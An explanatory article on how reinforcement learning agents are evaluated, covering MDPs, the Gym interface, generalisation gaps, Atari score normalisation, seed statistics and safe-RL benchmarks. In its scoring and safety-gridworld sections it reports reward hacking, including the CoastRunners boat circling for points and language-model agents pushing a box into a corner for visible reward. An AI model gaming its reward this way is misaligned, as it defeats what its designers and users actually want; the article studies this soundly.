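# Evaluation suites for reinforcement learning agents and how far their results transfer across domains

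## How a reinforcement learning agent is tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that records how well things went, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later, without being shown the right decision. It acts in an environment, which is usually software, such as a video game, a physics simulation of a robot or a text-based online shop. The environment takes the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward. Researchers tend to publish environments in suites, which are sets with common rules for training, testing and scoring. Most claims that one training method beats another are based on scores from such suites. How well those scores predict performance elsewhere depends on exactly what the test measured, which is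 easiest to see in a single run.

### One episode

The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit, maintains the field's standard software. Its tutorial *Create a Custom Environment* contains about the smallest useful example, in which an agent on a five-by-five grid has to reach a target square.

An episode is one run from start to finish. It begins with a reset, which puts the robot and the target on two different squares at random. The robot receives its first observation, which is two pairs of coordinates, such as (1, 0) for itself and (0, 3) for the target. It then picks one of four actions, a move of one square up, down, left or right. The environment carries out the move and returns a new observation and a reward, which is 1 if the robot and the target share a square and 0 otherwise. A robot that walks into the outer wall stays where it is. The shortest route from (1, 0) to (0, 3) takes four moves.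 If the robot follows it, it receives a reward of 1 on the fourth move and the episode terminates.

An untrained robot may wander for a very long time, so the tutorial also caps each episode at 300 steps. Ending an episode at the cap is called truncation, as opposed to termination. The distinction matters during training, when many algorithms estimate how much reward is still to come from each state. That amount is zero after termination but not after truncation, because the robot could have continued. Older versions of the software returned a single "done" flag in both cases and left the reason in a side field, which many programmers overlooked. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that when the maintainers checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a well-known algorithm, in July 2022, only one treated the two cases correctly.

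The rule for ending an episode also affects what the agent learns. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing car. If the episode terminates at the finish line, the best policy may cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a second later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the episode is truncated there instead, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race continued.

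### The same thing in symbols

The usual mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple

M = (S, A, R, T, p)

where S is the set of states and A the set of actions. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for getting from state s to state s′ by action a, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and p(s₀) is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened before. On the grid, a state is a pair of positions, so there are 25 × 24 = 600 possible starting layouts, and T is trivial because every move does what it should.

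The agent often cannot see the whole state. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations O and a function φ that maps each state to what the agent sees. If the grid robot received only its distance from the target, many layouts would look identical, and the robot would have to remember its earlier moves to work out which way to go.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state (or, under partial observability, after each history of observations). The sum of rewards over an episode is the return:

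G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the robot that reaches its target in four moves earns 0.99³, or about 0.97, and one that takes a hundred moves earns about 0.37. Without discounting (γ = 1), both earn 1. The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is its return averaged over starting states and chance events. Training is a search for a policy that makes J(π) large.

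Success is a coarser measure, and the success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot reached the target. On the grid, undiscounted return and success are the same. They differ in CartPole, the introductory example in the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage*, where the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Each step with the pole upright earns 1 and the time limit is 500 steps, so a perfect return is 500, compared with 1 on the grid. Because of such differences, suites often convert returns into normalised scores before averaging them.

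An algorithm is the training procedure that produces a policy. The most common baseline in these suites is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. PPO alternates between running the current policy to gather experience and making several passes of updates on that experience. It also clips the updates so that, in the best setting tested, the training objective stops increasing once a good action is 20% more likely than it was under the old policy. On the paper's seven simulated robot tasks, a version without any such limit scored worse on average than acting at random, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

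In a language-model agent, the policy is a large language model, which developers either prompt or train further by reinforcement learning. The agent follows the same loop as the grid robot, but its observations and actions are text. One of the test environments in *CAST* (2026) is ALFWorld, a simulated household. On each of up to 30 turns, the model reads a description of its surroundings and a list of permitted commands, then replies with one of the commands, such as to open or heat something.

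### A common interface

In 2016 OpenAI released Gym, a collection of environments that share one programming interface. According to Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, a user needs two functions. The reset function starts an episode and returns the first observation. The step function takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a signal of whether the episode is over. Each environment also declares the format of the actions it accepts, called the action space, and of the observations it produces, called the observation space. For example, the grid robot's action space is its four possible moves, and the observation space for an agent that plays a video game is a block of pixels. Brockman and colleagues deliberately standardised only the environment and left the agent's design to the user.

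This convention made suites interchangeable. A training program that relies only on reset, step and the two declared spaces will run on any environment whose spaces it can handle, so a researcher can switch environments by changing a name in the code. OpenAI put little work into Gym after its release, and by late 2020 nobody was maintaining it. Volunteers took over in early 2021. The Farama Foundation (2022) then announced Gymnasium, a continuation of the same code that existing programs could adopt by changing one line. Several widely used training libraries now work with it. Newer environments for language-model agents, such as those in *GEM* (2025), have the same reset and step functions.

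The shared interface lets the same code run on different suites, but it doesn't ensure that two environments test the same ability. Even a single environment can change over time. Mountain Car, a classic problem about a car on a hill, had a standard form for more than twenty years until Gym added a cutoff at 200 steps to help neural networks learn it (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Gym addressed such changes by adopting strict versioning, which gives an environment a new version number whenever its behaviour changes. The practice continues in Gymnasium, whose maintainers moved the Taxi environment to version 4 in April 2026 because its rain setting had not behaved as documented (Farama Foundation, *Gymnasium Release Notes*, 2026).

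### Testing a policy and testing an algorithm

An engineer who needs a controller for one particular robot might build a simulator of that machine, check how closely it matches the hardware, train a policy in it and then run the policy on the robot. The engineer needs to know whether this particular policy works, so the natural test is to freeze it, run many episodes and average the results.

Most published research instead uses benchmarks to test whether a method for obtaining policies is any good. This description of benchmarks, like the engineer's example, comes from *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024). Few researchers need an agent that plays Atari games. They use the games as a proxy for other problems, which may be hard even to specify. Testing an algorithm this way requires training a batch of policies from scratch, each with a different seed (the number that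 fixes the randomness of a run), and measuring how much their performance varies.

Patterson and colleagues compare a policy to an individual laboratory rat and an algorithm to a subspecies, which nobody would judge by one animal. Policies from the same algorithm differ because their neural networks start from different random weights and then learn from different experience. When Patterson and colleagues trained 30 agents with one algorithm in a simple maze, the best performed far better than the worst. One impressive policy is therefore weak evidence that its algorithm is good, and a good average for the algorithm doesn't guarantee that the particular policy chosen for use will perform well.

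Voelcker and colleagues explain that using a benchmark as a proxy assumes that an algorithm that does well on it should also do well on other environments with similar objectives. They add that researchers rarely check this assumption. Patterson and colleagues see a familiar environment mainly as a sanity check, since everyone knows what good performance on it looks like and a bad result points to a fault in the new algorithm. They doubt that ranking algorithms on small simulations is very useful. The two groups disagree about emphasis, and a reader who sides with Patterson and colleagues should give leaderboards rather little weight.

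### How far the test lies from training

In most of machine learning, researchers test a model on data held out from training. Gym had no held-out test set. Brockman and colleagues knew this was a weakness, and asked users to publish their code so others could judge whether an algorithm had been tuned too closely to the task. Testing on the training environment remained the norm for years. Kirk and colleagues point to earlier studies in which the resulting policies often failed when only the random seed of the starting state changed.

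The standard measure of this failure is the generalisation gap, performance under training conditions minus performance under test conditions:

gap = J(train) − J(test)

Suppose the grid robot trains on 100 of the 600 layouts, then reaches the target in 95% of those but only 60% of the other 500. Its gap in success rate is 35 percentage points. However, a robot that moves at random also has a gap of about zero, because it does equally badly on both sets, and test levels that happen to be easier than the training levels can hide a real failure. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking at test performance first, and using the gap only to break ties or when the user's main need is assurance that performance won't drop after deployment.

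A gap means little until one knows how the test conditions differed from training. They can be arranged as a ladder:

| Test condition | What changes | For the grid robot |
|---|---|---|
| Same environment | Only chance events | A layout from its training |
| New levels | Starting state or layout | A layout it has never met |
| New appearance | What the agent sees, with the same state underneath | A camera view of the grid in other colours |
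| New rules | Effects of actions, or the reward | Slippery squares |
| New domain | The whole task, often including the actions | An online shop made of text |
| Physical world | A machine replaces the simulation | A wheeled robot on a real floor |

The order is rough. A drastic change of colours may well hurt performance more than a slightly slippery floor, and the move to a physical robot tends to alter the appearance, the effects of actions and the starting states all at once. Research has also covered these kinds of change unevenly. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 varied the starting state and 29 the appearance, but only 20 varied the reward and 19 the effects of actions. This is largely because it is easier to rearrange or repaint a simulated world than to build one with adjustable physics. Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels,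 is a typical case. Under its standard protocol, agents are trained on 200 levels and tested on the full range.

A more basic problem in a new domain is that the agent may lack the actions it needs. The formal framework of Kirk and colleagues assumes a fixed set of actions, and a network with four outputs for four moves cannot operate a shop. Language-model agents avoid this problem because they read and write text in every domain, but this does not ensure that they succeed. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), a small language model trained in ALFWorld households succeeded in 66.7% of episodes in households it had not seen. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the same model succeeded in 5.7% of episodes.

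### Three meanings of transfer

That last comparison concerns policy transfer, which means that a trained policy performs well in a domain it was not trained in. The experimenter trains the policy once, freezes it and tests it in another domain. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trains an agent in one of four environments (an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a household and a science laboratory) and tests it in the other three.

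Ranking transfer is about whether algorithms keep their order on a new suite, with no trained policy carried over. If PPO beats a rival on a suite of video games, and beats it again after both are trained from scratch on a suite of simulated robots, the ranking has transferred, even if a policy trained on the games would be useless on the robots. Rankings can also fail to transfer between similar tasks, as Voelcker and colleagues found with two versions of a one-legged robot called Hopper.

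Predictive validity is how well scores in one setting forecast scores in another. Suppose a laboratory trains ten walking policies and scores each one in simulation and then on a physical robot. If every policy scores 30 percentage points lower on the robot, the policies transfer poorly, but the simulated scores predict the real ones very well because the laboratory can simply subtract 30 points. If all ten policies walk well on the robot but the best in simulation is as likely as not to be the worst on the robot, the policies have transferred, but the simulated scores do not help the laboratory choose between them.

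## Turning episodes into scores

Every claim about transfer compares scores. To turn episodes into a score, researchers have to decide what to count in an episode, which episodes to include, how to put different tasks on one scale, and how to average over tasks and seeds. Any of these decisions can change which algorithm scores highest.

### Reward and task completion

Return, the quantity that training increases, is the obvious score to use, but it measures performance on the task only if the agent can't collect much reward without doing the task. A well-known failure occurred in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in an internal OpenAI benchmark. Players score by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The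 agent caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way instead of finishing the race, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, a reward given on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Shaping can change which policy is best. Suppose the designer of the five-by-five grid gives the robot an extra 0.1 for every step towards its target. A robot that takes the direct route of four moves earns 4 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.4. A robot that steps towards the target and back again until the 300-step limit earns 150 × 0.1 = 15. If the designer also subtracts 0.1 for every step away, the loop earns nothing and the direct route is best again. This second scheme is "potential-based", meaning that each shaping reward is the value assigned to the new state minus the value assigned to the old one, so the rewards cancel out when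 the robot returns to where it started.

Success rate avoids the problem but is coarser, so reporting both is often worthwhile. In Mountain Car, the agent loses a point for every step until the car gets up the hill, and a failed episode scores exactly −200. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to write and revise training algorithms, reports a return of −200 on all ten seeds for its baseline and an average of −144.9 for its evolved program. Hardly any run scores near that average, because a run either solves the task at about −130 or fails. The success rate, which rose from 0 in 10 to 8 in 10, is much easier to interpret.

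### Atari and the human-normalised score

Many of the field's scoring conventions developed around the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a suite that runs Atari 2600 games. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) as a test of general agents, which learn many different games without being designed for any of them. The agent sees the screen, chooses among up to 18 joystick actions and receives the points it scores as reward. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues consider it an advantage that an independent party made the games, so no researcher designed them to suit a method. They also warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the point of the game.

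Points in one game aren't comparable with points in another. A professional human player averages about 12 in Boxing and about 42,000 in Seaquest. Researchers therefore rescale each game's score with two reference points:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

A human-normalized score is 0 for random play and 1 for play that matches the human reference. The reference scores are fixed numbers that papers take from earlier work. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists Breakout scores of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human. The algorithm introduced in *NASDAQ* (2026) scores 17 in Breakout, so its normalized score is (17 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or 0.53. In Boxing, where the references are 0.1 and 12.1, the same algorithm scores 75, for a normalized score of 6.24.

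The rescaling also weights the games rather arbitrarily. Twelve more points in Boxing add as much to the normalised score as 42,000 more in Seaquest. A score of 1 means the agent matches the human average in that list, which may be far below the best possible play.

### The rules of an Atari test

In the original ALE, each game began in the same state and the same sequence of actions always led to the same result, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm they call the Brute, which records everything it has tried, replays the best sequence so far and occasionally deviates at random to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

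Their remedy is sticky actions, which give the environment a 25% chance at every frame of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. In Asterix, this cut the Brute's average score from 6,909 to 308, while the score of DQN, which learns to react to the screen, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. In Space Invaders, the Brute fell from 1,432 to 148 and DQN's score barely changed. Some researchers had instead started each episode with a random number of idle moves. The game is still deterministic after that, so memorised sequences keep working, and in Freeway the idle moves have no effect. Others had replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, which can throw the player off the pyramid in Q\*bert. With sticky actions, an agent that sees an unwanted move continuing can choose a different one at the next frame.

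Sticky actions test only robustness to small disturbances. The levels, appearance and rules stay the same as in training, so Atari ranks lowest on the scale of how much test conditions differ from training.

Machado and colleagues also recommended ending episodes when the game is over rather than when the player loses a life, tuning an algorithm's settings on a few training games before testing it on the rest, and measuring training in frames rather than episodes. Better play often makes episodes longer, so counting episodes gives a good agent extra experience. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, one agent might spend 9,999 steps exploring a maze in its first episode, while another reaches the goal by chance after 100. By the second episode, the first agent looks like the faster learner, although it has had about a hundred times as much experience.

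A score also depends on which episodes count. DQN was evaluated repeatedly during training, and the reported results came from the best version. This hides instability, because an agent may play well for a while and then collapse. Machado and colleagues recommend averaging the last 100 training episodes before fixed points, the last of them at 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be too high, because it is partly due to luck. When *RLDISCOVER* re-ran the PPO and DQN programs that had won its selection process, the new scores were lower on seven of nine tasks.

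Not all papers have adopted these repairs. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) uses sticky actions and withholds information about lives. *JEDI* (2026) uses an older version of the games, in which sticky actions are off by default, to match previous work on the same benchmark. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) turns sticky actions on, but its software applies one four-frame repeat on top of another, so its agents choose an action once every 16 frames, about a quarter of a second of play, instead of the usual four. The paper discloses this and treats all its own Atari runs alike, so its internal comparisons are valid, but its scores aren't directly comparable with those of other papers.

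### Averaging over games

An algorithm tested on 26 games with five seeds has 130 normalised scores, and most readers want one number. Four are in common use:

- The mean averages the scores over all games.
- The median takes each game's average over seeds and finds the middle game.
- The interquartile mean pools all the runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.
- The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target, usually 1. A run that scores x contributes 1 − x if it is below the target and nothing if it is above, so lower is better.

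Take four games with one run each and normalised scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 20. The mean is 21.2 / 4 = 5.3. The median is halfway between 0.4 and 0.6, or 0.5, and the interquartile mean is the average of the same two scores, also 0.5. The optimality gap is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0) / 4 = 0.45. Changing a single score shows what each statistic responds to:

| Statistic | Original scores | If the 20 were 2 | If the 0.2 were 0 |
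|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.3 | 0.8 | 5.25 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Optimality gap | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The mean suggests that the agent is five times as good as a human, although it is below human level in three games out of four. Real results can be distorted in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports two algorithms with normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. That one game adds more than 0.9 to a mean over 55 games.

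The median responds too little to individual scores, since an algorithm can score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean as a compromise. It averages the middle half of the scores, so it resists outliers but reflects more of the results than the median does. The optimality gap measures how far scores fall short of a target, so it registers failures but ignores any improvement beyond the target.

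The interquartile mean discards the top and bottom quarters of runs. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that these extreme runs consistently come from the same games rather than occurring by chance. Almost every run of Boxing, Crazy Climber and Krull is in the top quarter, and other games are just as reliably in the bottom quarter. The statistic therefore largely measures performance on games of medium difficulty, and it might not change if a researcher made the first real progress on a game where every agent had failed.

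The choice of statistic can reverse a ranking. In *NASDAQ*, the new algorithm has a mean of 0.93 on a 26-game benchmark, well ahead of an older method, SPR, at 0.65. By interquartile mean, SPR is slightly ahead, at 0.43 against 0.42. Boxing alone, where the new algorithm scored 75 and SPR scored 38, accounts for about 0.12 of the difference in means. Checking a performance profile, a curve that shows what fraction of runs exceeded each possible score, is a sensible precaution. If one algorithm's curve is above another's everywhere, the choice of statistic hardly matters, but in large suites the curves usually cross.

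### How many runs a comparison needs

All of these statistics vary with the random seeds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, ten times on a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. Although both groups used the same algorithm, a standard statistical test found a significant difference between the two averages (p = 0.0016). This was one split on one task, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

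Details that papers often omit also affected scores. Three published implementations of TRPO, using networks of the same size, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. PPO's score on Hopper, the one-legged robot, fell from 2,790 to 61 when Henderson and colleagues enlarged its policy network and changed nothing else. A new method can look impressive simply because the baseline had bad settings.

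Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of seeds much more thoroughly. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark that tests learning from little data by allowing an agent 100,000 steps, or roughly two hours of play, in each of 26 games. They trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, producing 13,000 trained policies, and scored each policy over 100 episodes. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from this pool to see what a paper with three, five or ten runs might have reported.

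The medians varied a great deal from one draw to the next. The published figures had ranked OTR above DER, but the full data suggested that DER might be the better algorithm. The median was also biased when runs were few. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's advantage over a competitor. Detecting a 10% improvement reliably would take about 100 runs with the median and considerably fewer with the interquartile mean. Some of the apparent progress came from scoring rules. The reported score for an algorithm called CURL was the best evaluation reached during training, and when Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to the older DER, it scored far above CURL.

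Few laboratories can do 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval, calculated with the stratified bootstrap. A computer draws a new set of runs for each game from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. On Atari 100k, these intervals were about the right width with ten runs per game and too narrow with three.

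Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. For *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, they ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small classic environments, with about 334,000 runs of each algorithm-environment pair. They used these runs to approximate each algorithm's true performance, then checked intervals computed from small samples against it. With every environment weighted equally, the bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often when there were fewer than about 100 seeds per pair. Even at 100 seeds, the intervals were about 0.15 wide on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1.

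They also tested a stricter weighting, chosen so that no algorithm can come first merely because the weights suit it. This made the intervals more trustworthy but even wider. Under this weighting, identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one algorithm outperformed the others in every environment. For eight algorithms and 14 environments, 1,000 seeds means 112,000 training runs. These environments are tiny, and larger ones need far more computation. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure of more than 1,000 GPU days for five full-length runs on each of about 50 Atari games, so 1,000 runs per game would occupy one GPU for over 500 years.

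The two groups disagree about whether ten runs can be enough partly because they averaged scores differently. Jordan and colleagues used the mean because they wanted a measure that includes an algorithm's worst results. Rare failures affect the mean and can easily be absent from a sample of ten, whereas the interquartile mean mostly discards them. Jordan and colleagues also required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once. A researcher who cares about typical performance therefore needs fewer runs than one who cares about reliability, but five runs are too few for either to separate two closely matched algorithms. Jordan and colleagues suggest that researchers soften their claims about rankings and spend more effort on experiments that explain how an algorithm works, which often need far less computing.

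A narrow interval can mislead because it describes uncertainty about an average. It shrinks as runs are added, even if their scores vary widely. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the runs failed with scores near zero, below even the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean. They propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, which matters more than the interval to someone who plans to train one policy and use it.

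### What papers report now, and where Atari stands

Reporting has improved since 2021, but the number of runs has not grown much. *From Observations to Events* (2026) gives all four statistics with bootstrap intervals, performance profiles and the probability that its method beats each rival on a randomly chosen game. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) uses interquartile means, intervals and profiles, with five seeds per game. *MHWA* (2026) reports three seeds on 14 games. Its interquartile mean is 0.884, with an interval from 0.736 to 1.031, so the agent could be below or above human level. On Atlantis, its three runs scored about 673,000, 1.1 million and 3.3 million.

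Scores from small samples can still be misleading. The evolved Mountain Car program in *RLDISCOVER* averaged −178.6 on an initial three seeds, two of which failed, and −144.9 on a later ten. Small samples can also understate uncertainty. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), three runs had similar scores by chance and gave a narrower interval than twenty did.

"Performance on Atari" now means several different things, depending on the games and the amount of training:

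| Agent and source | Games | Training per game | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, in *NASDAQ* | 26 | 400,000 frames | 0.54 |
| BBF, in Feigenbaum and colleagues | 26 | 400,000 frames | 0.84 |
| MeanQ-BBF, in Feigenbaum and colleagues | 26 | 400,000 frames | 0.96 |
| Wayfarer, in Lintunen and Machado | 10 hard games | 200 million frames | 0.65 |

The first three rows are for Atari 100k, where each step lasts four frames. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and practises inside it. BBF is a large network trained to learn from little data, and MeanQ-BBF averages the estimates of five such networks. MeanQ-BBF's lead over BBF is modest. It won on 15 of 26 games and needed about eight times as much computing. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports results for longer training, 10 million frames, on a wider set of games.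 DreamerV3 has an interquartile mean of 1.46 and a mean of 3.74 there. PPO, with the same amount of training, has a mean of −0.09, slightly worse than random play.

Progress has been slow on Wayfarer's ten games, mostly because rewards are rare or come long after the actions that earned them. A few failures pull its mean (0.54) below its median (0.69). In Pitfall!, none of the four agents that Lintunen and Machado compared had a positive return. But these results are for particular training budgets and methods. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human reference on all 57 games of the usual set, using far more experience, gathered from many copies of each game at once.

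General-purpose models that can read images are still well behind specialists at Atari games. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) had several of these models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, play 20 games in 30-second stretches, pausing the game while the model chose its moves. PPO agents, each trained on a single game, came first in 14 of the 16 games for which they were available. The general-purpose models had not practised the games, and newer ones have since appeared. Fu and colleagues also switched off sticky actions and restarted any game that ended early, because under the normal rules a short instruction to stay alive could change an episode's length and score.

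## Navigation tasks with safety costs

Atari scores count only points, so an agent can take any risk that raises its score. A delivery robot also has to avoid doing harm, so suites for safe reinforcement learning record both the return for each episode and a cost that counts unsafe events, such as entering a hazard. The algorithm has to maximize the return while keeping the cost under a limit. Many of these suites use navigation tasks, because reaching a destination without hitting anything is about the simplest case in which speed and safety conflict.

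### A limit instead of a penalty

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d to the ordinary MDP. If J_C(π) is the expected total cost of an episode under policy π, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A designer could instead subtract the cost from the reward, but would then have to guess how large a penalty each unsafe event should carry. If the penalty is too small, the robot drives through the hazards, and if it is too large, the robot may not move at all. A limit on the cost is easier to specify. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed making this constrained form the field's standard.

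Many algorithms still use a price internally, but they adjust it during training. This price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the agent trains to increase

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm also updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops below zero.

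Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.01 and λ starts at 0. A shortcut through a hazard gains the robot 2 extra points of reward and incurs 3 units of cost, so it is worth taking when 2 − 3λ is positive, that is, when λ is below 0.67. At first the robot takes every shortcut and its cost averages 100. The update raises λ by 0.01 × (100 − 25) to 0.75, so the shortcut is no longer worth taking and the robot goes round the hazards. Its cost falls to 15, and λ drops by 0.1 to 0.65, which makes the shortcut worth taking again.

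A real policy changes over many updates, so λ tends to keep rising for a while after the robot starts acting more safely, and to keep falling after it starts acting less safely. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe this oscillation as a common weakness of Lagrangian methods. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, note that the Lagrangian version of TRPO has no theoretical guarantee of meeting the limit. One popular fix uses a PID controller, a tool from engineering, which damps the oscillation by also responding to how fast the cost is changing.

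### From gridworlds to robots

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017), the first well-known safety suite, uses small grids to illustrate eight safety problems. In each grid, the agent receives a reward. A separate performance function, which the agent never sees, measures what the designers actually wanted. Leike and colleagues call a problem one of robustness if the reward and performance function are identical, and one of specification if they differ.

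In the side-effects grid, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each step loses 1. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports a return of 45 for an agent that pushes the box straight down and 43 for one that takes a longer route and pushes it sideways. The short route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. The hidden function deducts 10 points for this, so under that function the short route scores 35 and the longer one 43.

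The two algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested learned to collect the visible reward but did badly on the hidden measure, as one would expect, since they had no information about it. Language-model agents had the same problem in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), averaging 32.3 points of visible reward in the box-pushing world and 22.8 on the hidden measure. The difference is nearly the full corner penalty, which suggests that they pushed the box into the corner in most episodes.

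Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, made the problem more like engineering, because the designers list the dangers in advance and the agent receives the cost as a signal while it trains. Its three robots are Point, which moves on a flat floor; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. In the goal task, the robot moves to a target, which then reappears somewhere else. In the button task, it has to touch whichever of several buttons is lit, and in the push task, it moves a box to a target. The obstacles include hazards (circles on the floor that the robot can enter but shouldn't), fragile vases, solid pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The robot perceives its surroundings through a simulated lidar, a ring of readings that show how close the nearest object of each type is in each direction.

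*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite after its underlying software lost support. It added two robots (a racing car and a four-legged "ant"), speed-limit tasks, camera input and tasks for several robots at once, and it reports tests of 16 algorithms across 54 environments. Researchers usually set the cost limit at 25 per episode, so if each step inside a hazard costs 1, a robot can spend 25 steps of an episode in hazards and still count as safe.

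### CRAX

Published in June 2026, *CRAX* is a successor to Safety-Gymnasium that runs entirely on a graphics processor. On three tasks that both suites share, its peak speed was 25 to 180 times higher. It has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty:

| Task | Robot | What earns reward | What incurs cost | From Level 1 to Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Point | Reaching targets | Entering or hitting hazards | 12 hazards become 20 |
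| Push | Point | Pushing a block to targets | Entering or hitting hazards | The target starts to move |
| Circle | Point | Circling at a set radius | Leaving the arena, touching hazards | The arena shrinks and gains 2 hazards |
| Velocity | Humanoid | Moving forward | Exceeding a speed limit | The limit halves |
| Height | Humanoid | Moving forward | Rising above a low ceiling | The ceiling drops from 1.3 m to 1 m |
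| Lift | Six-legged spider | Walking forward | Letting certain feet touch the floor | 2 such feet become 4 |
| Pathway | Two-legged walker | Walking along a path | Stepping in hazards, falling | The gaps between hazards shrink |
| Reach | Two-jointed arm | Approaching a target | Touching hazards with the arm | 4 hazards become 10 |

The experiment compared seven safe RL methods with plain PPO, which ignores the cost. Each method trained for 500 million steps with ten seeds on each of eight tasks at three levels, giving 24 comparisons. The final policies ran for 128 evaluation episodes. A method counts as safe on a task if its average cost is below 25, and it wins if it has the highest reward among the safe methods.

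| Method | How it treats the cost | Wins | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-Cost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed price | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts the price with a multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the price and damps the swings | 1 | 79% |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent how much of its budget is left | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the limit is exceeded | 8 | 71% |
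| FOCOPS | Builds the limit into each small policy update | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |

PPO-Cost shows why a fixed penalty works badly. With a penalty weight of 1 throughout, its average cost at Level 1 was 151 on Push and 1 on Velocity. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit in 23 of 24 contests but often gave up most of the reward. On Push at Level 3 it earned 5.8, while FOCOPS earned 40.8, also within the limit. P3O won the most contests but exceeded the limit in seven.

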